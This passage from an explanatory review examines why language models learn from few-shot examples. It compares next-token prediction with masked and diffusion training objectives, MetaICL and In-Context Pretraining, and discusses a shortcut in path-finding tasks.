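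Letey and colleagues found that their measure also predicts the errors of ordinary, nonlinear transformers on this regression problem. No one can calculate the measure for a language model, because that would require a description of all the tasks in its training text. The analysis includes only the error on the final answer in each sequence, so it leaves out the reward for predicting well after a few examples.

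### Structure a model represents but does not use

A model can also adapt to a text and then fail to use what it learned from it for a different purpose. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with arbitrary words arranged in a grid. The model saw only a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on the grid, in which each step moves to a neighbouring word. Earlier research had found that the model's internal representations of the words gradually come to reflect the grid, with those of neighbouring words becoming more similar. The researchers confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models from Google and in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

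The models reliably chose a neighbouring word when the walk formed the beginning of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the walk came in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their answer, even though their representations of the grid were just as good. Answering a question about the walk differs only slightly from the continuation that next-token prediction trains, but the difference was enough to hurt performance.

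A second test added a few-shot task. After the walk, the prompt contained up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it, followed by a new word. To apply the rule, the model had to use the grid it had inferred. The four models reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid and did worse on larger ones. For the rule "one step down", choosing a random neighbour from the walk would already score 33% on that four-by-four grid.

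The models could often apply the rule when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, and some exceeded 75% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. Their representations of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the few-shot examples than during the walk, and longer walks did not help.

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which were among the leading models at the time and could write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Each received a walk of 1,500 tokens. On a four-by-four grid, this is enough for each possible step to occur about 30 times, so a lack of evidence cannot explain a failure. These models did better than the others when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Given an explicit description of the grid, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often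 but not always recognised that it was a grid.

These failures involve an unusual kind of prompt, and the models had all received further training after next-token prediction, so the results do not isolate the effect of next-token prediction. They do show that a model can adapt accurately to a text, even in a way that is detectable inside the model, and still fail to apply the result to a new task. The transfer premise requires the ability to apply it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that targeted training might provide this ability, which would again mean rewarding it directly.

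### Recognition and the incentive

Task recognition is one way of learning from delayed answers. In the Marie Curie example, revealing two nationalities lowered the loss on the third from 3.25 bits to 0.82, although the model learned no new fact about her. Next-token prediction rewards this reduction like any other. When codebooks are reused, next-token prediction even favours recognition over learning each word separately. Evidence that models mostly recognise tasks is therefore compatible with the incentive premise.

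Such evidence limits what the incentive can explain. Irie and Lake compare language models with networks that had to learn every label from the context. Much of what GPT-3 did with examples required less learning from context. On WebQuestions, for instance, the examples did not contain the answer to the next question, so GPT-3 had to supply it from its weights. The comparison with metalearning fits better where the examples provide information the weights could not have held, such as an arbitrary set of labels or the slope of a particular line. Large models can learn such details when the task has a familiar form, but there is much weaker evidence that they can do so when the task's structure is also new.

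## Few-shot learning under other training objectives

If few-shot learning depended on delayed feedback, models trained without such feedback should be bad at few-shot learning. Next-token prediction combines three features that other objectives separate: every prediction counts in the loss, the correct answers enter the context in order, and the model predicts from earlier text alone.

| Training objective | Predictions that count in the loss | Does the model receive the answer after predicting it? | What the model predicts from |
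|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Every token | Yes, one step later | Earlier text |
| Masked prediction | Hidden tokens, often about 15% of the text | No | Text on both sides |
| Masked diffusion | Hidden tokens, from almost none to all | Not in training | Text on both sides |
| MetaICL | The answer to the final question | No | Earlier examples and their answers |
| In-Context Pretraining | Every token | Yes, one step later | Earlier text, including related documents |

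### Filling in hidden words

In masked prediction, the model predicts hidden tokens in a text from the remaining ones. With the second "kettle" hidden, the example sentence becomes "The kettle boiled and the ___ whistled." The model can use the first "kettle", as in next-token prediction, but it can also use "whistled", which would not yet be in a next-token model's context. The loss measures only the prediction of the hidden word. The training step then ends, so the correct word never enters the model's context as feedback on its guess.

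The visible words can still serve as worked examples. If a document gives the meaning of "dax" five times and one is hidden, the model can copy the meaning from any of the other four. This is close to the synchronous-label setting, with several labelled examples and one prediction. Like the delay in the 2001 experiments, hiding the answer also stops the model from simply passing it to the output.

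Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, tested whether this kind of training is enough for few-shot learning. He used DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion weights that came out a month after GPT-3, without training it further. He generated text by placing three hidden tokens and an end marker after the prompt, adding the model's prediction for the first hidden token to the text, and repeating. With only one hidden token, the model tended to end the text at once. For multiple-choice questions, he scored each option by hiding each of its tokens in turn, along with the next two tokens. He used OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts for every task except translation.

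The table compares DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters. Translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Most of the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Group of tests | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | DeBERTa, no examples | DeBERTa, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 55.9 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
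| Text completion and pronouns | 65.9 | 66.8 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| Translation | 3.2 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Factual questions and common sense | 34.4 | 40.3 | 31.4 | 36.3 |

(The GPT-3 figures in the second row are averages of the individual scores, because the averages printed in the paper do not match them.)

Examples helped DeBERTa in every group of tasks. Its gain was about the same as GPT-3's on language understanding, larger on text completion and smaller on translation. It was much worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts, answering 9.9% of WebQuestions correctly with examples, against 19.6% for GPT-3. Samuel suggests that a masked model often finds a fact elsewhere in the visible text during training and so has less need to store it. This would be the reverse of the fading experiments, in which stored knowledge weakened the incentive to use the context.

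The comparison with GPT-3 cannot show which objective is better. DeBERTa's training took over three times as much computation, but its text collection was cleaner, several times smaller and almost entirely English, which probably accounts for some of its poor translation. DeBERTa's improvement from examples doesn't depend on this comparison, and it shows that a model can become a few-shot learner without ever receiving the answers to its own predictions in training.

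### How diffusion models reward early learning

Diffusion language models turn masked prediction into a way of writing whole passages. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights. For each training text, the software picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability $t$. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \text{ hidden}} \log_2 p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right],$$

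where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, values of $t$ and choices of hidden tokens. Dividing by $t$ compensates for the smaller number of predictions when few tokens are hidden. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token of the answer hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, hides the rest again and repeats. The answer builds up over several steps, but from the model's own guesses, so no true answers arrive in this phase either.

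The random value of $t$ matters for few-shot learning. Take the earlier document with four invented words, each defined five times, and suppose that training hides only the meanings. When the model predicts one meaning of "dax", the other four uses may show anywhere from none to four of theirs. With $t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, these five cases are equally likely. A model that needs one exposure to learn a word therefore fails in one case out of five, and a model that needs three exposures fails in three out of five. In next-token prediction, they fail on the first use and on the first three uses respectively, so the proportions are identical. The expected totals are also the same as before:

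| Learner | Next-token loss in bits | Masked diffusion loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 60 | 60 |
| Learns a word after three exposures | 36 | 36 |
| Learns a word after one exposure | 12 | 12 |

On this document, masked diffusion rewards fast learning exactly as much as next-token prediction does, without revealing answers in order.

Training that hides a fixed share of tokens, as DeBERTa's did, still rewards the use of context but gives a weaker incentive to learn from very few examples. If training hides each meaning independently with a probability of 15%, at least three of the other four are visible 89% of the time. The slower learner then has only 11% of the loss of a model that ignores the context, compared with 60% under the other two objectives. Learning from fewer examples would reduce its loss only slightly, because it rarely has to predict from one or two.

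### Few-shot results for diffusion models

Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA against LLaMA 3, a next-token model of the same size from Meta, with the same procedure for both. These are their scores, in per cent, on some of the tests with examples in the prompt:

| Test | Examples | LLaDA | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 3 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
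| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 5 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| MBPP (short computer programs) | 4 | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 5 | 69.9 | 50.7 |

LLaDA performed about as well as LLaMA 3 overall, although it was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA 3 on 15 trillion. Nie and colleagues think that differences in the training data probably explain both its strengths and its weaknesses. They also trained next-token models on LLaDA's data, including one with 1 billion weights and the same architecture. With equal computation, the two kinds of model did about equally well across six tests. This comparison is better evidence than the one with LLaMA 3, but the researchers lacked the resources to extend it to the full LLaDA model.

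These scores don't show how much the examples contributed. Adding fifty examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-3's accuracy on ARC Challenge, and LLaDA's scores with examples might likewise depend heavily on what it learned in training. A stricter test would give the same diffusion model the same questions with and without examples, as Samuel did with DeBERTa.

A successor, iLLaDA, has further narrowed the gap with next-token models. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and reported the results in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9% over eight tests, compared with 51.1% for LLaDA and 63.3% for Qwen2.5, a next-token model of similar size. The 0.6-point lead over Qwen2.5 means little, because the same Qwen model averaged 69.6% on these tests in a different evaluation, quoted in the LLaDA paper.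 The researchers also lacked the computing power for a fully matched comparison with next-token models.

Other diffusion models are poor evidence on this question because they began as next-token models. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4, using less than a tenth of Gemma 4's original token budget. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* lists a score of 77.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 82.6% for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma may have inherited any few-shot ability it has from next-token prediction.

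### Examples on either side of the question

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) compared the two objectives much more cleanly in a small experiment. They trained pairs of small transformers on the same text with the same settings, one model in each pair by next-token prediction and the other by masked diffusion. They then gave the models 256 random tokens followed by a copy of the same tokens, and measured how much the repetition raised the probability of the correct token.

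Both kinds of model learned to copy, but only with at least two layers. The ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and somewhat earlier in the diffusion models, which also learned to copy backwards. In these models, one attention head recorded the token before a gap and another recorded the token after it. Induction heads in the next layer used this information to find the matching passage earlier or later in the text. Induction heads can therefore form without delayed feedback.

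The benefit of repetition depended on what was visible around the gap. These are the results for two-layer models, converted to bits:

| Model | Visible next to the gap | Gain from repetition in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Left side | 5.0 |
| Diffusion | Left side | 3.2 |
| Diffusion | Both sides | 6.3 |

The diffusion model did better when it could see context on both sides and worse when it could see only the left. An ordinary few-shot prompt resembles the left-only condition, since nothing useful follows the final question. Next-token training may therefore prepare a model better for such prompts, although the evidence comes from models with at most three layers copying random tokens.

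Diffusion models also allow the question to come before the examples. In *Where to Place the Query?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, prompts with four examples and tried the question in every possible position. Accuracy was highest with the question last on GSM8K, as in a normal prompt, and with the question first on Sudoku. The effect was small in absolute terms. On GSM8K, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across question positions, compared with 1.4 across different sets of examples. In each case, the question attended most strongly to the nearest examples.

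### Is the delay necessary?

These results rule out a strong version of the delayed-feedback argument, in which few-shot learning requires the model to guess first and receive the answer afterwards. DeBERTa and LLaDA were trained without answers arriving in order and without being restricted to earlier text, yet both could use examples. Irie and Lake make only the weaker claim that next-token prediction *can* provide the incentive. But if other objectives also provide it, delayed feedback can't be what distinguishes language models.

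Under all these objectives, the loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens for which the rest of the text offers useful evidence. In next-token prediction the hidden token comes later in the text, and in masked prediction it is replaced by a mask. In both cases the model can see the answers to *other* questions and lowers its loss by using them. The calculation with the invented words suggests that, to learn from few examples, a model must also often have to predict from little evidence during training. Next-token prediction meets this condition because tokens near the start of a text have little before them, and masked diffusion meets it because it sometimes masks nearly the whole text.

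Nie, Zhu and colleagues suggest more broadly in their LLaDA paper that in-context learning is an intrinsic property of any proper conditional generative model (one that learns the probabilities of text given other text) trained on consistently structured language. This goes further than their experiments can support, because a model could learn those probabilities from data where using examples never improves prediction, such as flips of a single biased coin. The claim may also be too narrow, because they regard a varying share of hidden tokens as an important difference between LLaDA and older masked models, yet DeBERTa learned from examples with a fixed share.

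Showing the model each token only after it has made its prediction could still make few-shot learning more efficient. Next-token training scores a prediction at every position in one pass, while DeBERTa's training scored only 15% of the tokens it processed. Nobody has yet compared large models that have the same data, computation and number of scored predictions, and differ only in whether they see the answers in order.

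### Training on examples and related documents

Researchers have also tried to strengthen the incentive directly. In each experiment in *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2022) continued training GPT-2 on few-shot prompts built from at most 61 of the 142 datasets in their collection. At each step, they drew several examples from one dataset, showed the model the answers to all but the last, and computed the loss only on its prediction of the last answer. They then tested the model on datasets not used in its training.

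MetaICL did better than the same model without this training. It also did better than a model trained on the same datasets without examples in the prompt, so the gain did not come only from practising similar tasks. With 770 million weights, it outperformed a model nearly eight times its size, and it sometimes matched models fine-tuned on the test task itself. Training on varied tasks was important. Irie and Lake would expect this kind of improvement from an explicit incentive. However, the later finding that random labels hardly reduced MetaICL's performance suggests that it had mostly become better at recognising tasks.

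MetaICL's loss counts only the last answer in each prompt, so it does not directly reward learning early in the prompt. In *You Only Fine-tune Once*, He, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts with many examples and counted every answer in the loss, which is closer to next-token prediction. These models clearly outperformed ones fine-tuned on prompts with few or no examples and came close to models fine-tuned separately for each task. Since the prompts were also much longer, the comparison does not isolate the effect of counting every answer.

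*In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) keeps the training objective but changes the order of the training documents. Developers normally fill a model's context window by joining unrelated documents. The earlier documents are then almost no help in predicting the start of the next one, so training gives the model little incentive to use them. Shi, Min and colleagues instead placed related documents one after another. They represented each document as a list of numbers, used these to find similar documents, and then looked for an order that included every document once and kept similar ones together.

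They trained models of between 300 million and 7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens in this order. Compared with ordinary training, scores rose by an average of 8% on few-shot tasks and 15% on reading comprehension. Models were also 16% better at following their context when it conflicted with what they had stored. The objective and the documents were the same as in ordinary training, so the improvement must come from the order of the documents, which made earlier text helpful more often. This supports the data premise more directly than the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because these models were trained from scratch.

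### When revealed answers make a task too easy

Revealing the answers also has a drawback. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task in which a model can use the correct tokens in its context to avoid learning what its developers intend.

The task is to find a path through a graph, a set of numbered points joined by arrows. Several separate paths lead outwards from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. For example, suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8 and the prompt lists these arrows in random order:

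- 3 → 9
- 5 → 2
- 7 → 5
- 9 → 4
- 7 → 3
- 2 → 8

The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5. A model working forwards must choose between 5 and 3 at the first step, and the right choice depends on where each path ends.

In next-token training, the model receives the correct 5 before it has to predict 2. It can then find the arrow that starts at 5 and copy the number at the other end, much as an induction head would. It can find 8 the same way. Only the first step needs planning, and the later steps no longer help the model learn to plan it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

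They trained transformers and Mamba models, each on 200,000 graphs that had the same shape but were numbered differently, and tested them on new graphs of that shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they found the correct path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Starting from a trained GPT-2 model did not help. When given a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as one would expect if they were only looking up the next arrow.

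Two changes to the training support this explanation. In the first, the researchers had the models write the path backwards from the goal, which turned every step into a simple lookup. Even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. In the second, they replaced the correct answers in the input with an uninformative token, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Most models could no longer fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new problems. In the run the researchers examined in detail, the model learned later points on the path before earlier ones, which suggests that it had discovered how to work backwards.

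The failure bears more on the mechanism premise than on the incentive. With five paths, a model that guesses the first step has a loss of at least $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits on each new graph, and a model that plans has none. The objective therefore rewards planning, but training doesn't find the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the solution is hard to find because it combines several lookups, which must all be correct to get the first step right. A partly correct method doesn't lower the loss, so the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the length of the path.

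This differs from the more familiar objection that small errors accumulate as a next-token model generates text. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Checking and correcting the answer could repair such mistakes, but it would help much less here, because the model has never learned which first step to take.

Frydenlund replied in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that next-token training can solve the task in other settings, and that part of the difficulty comes from how the prompt represents the graph. Results improved when the training data showed the same graph several times with different goals, because the model had to attend to the goal. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he agreed that the shortcut absorbs the useful training signal, but presented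 several ways for ordinary next-token architectures to overcome it. He also argued that the task is hard because it is so minimal that it offers no easier intermediate problem from which a model could learn part of the solution.

These replies make the result less general. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that similar shortcuts could harm story-writing, where an author may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict appears first in the text. But they did not test this, and ordinary text contains many easier problems that might teach a model to look ahead. Still, the result shows that revealing an answer can lower the loss on later tokens while removing the practice that a harder prediction would have given.
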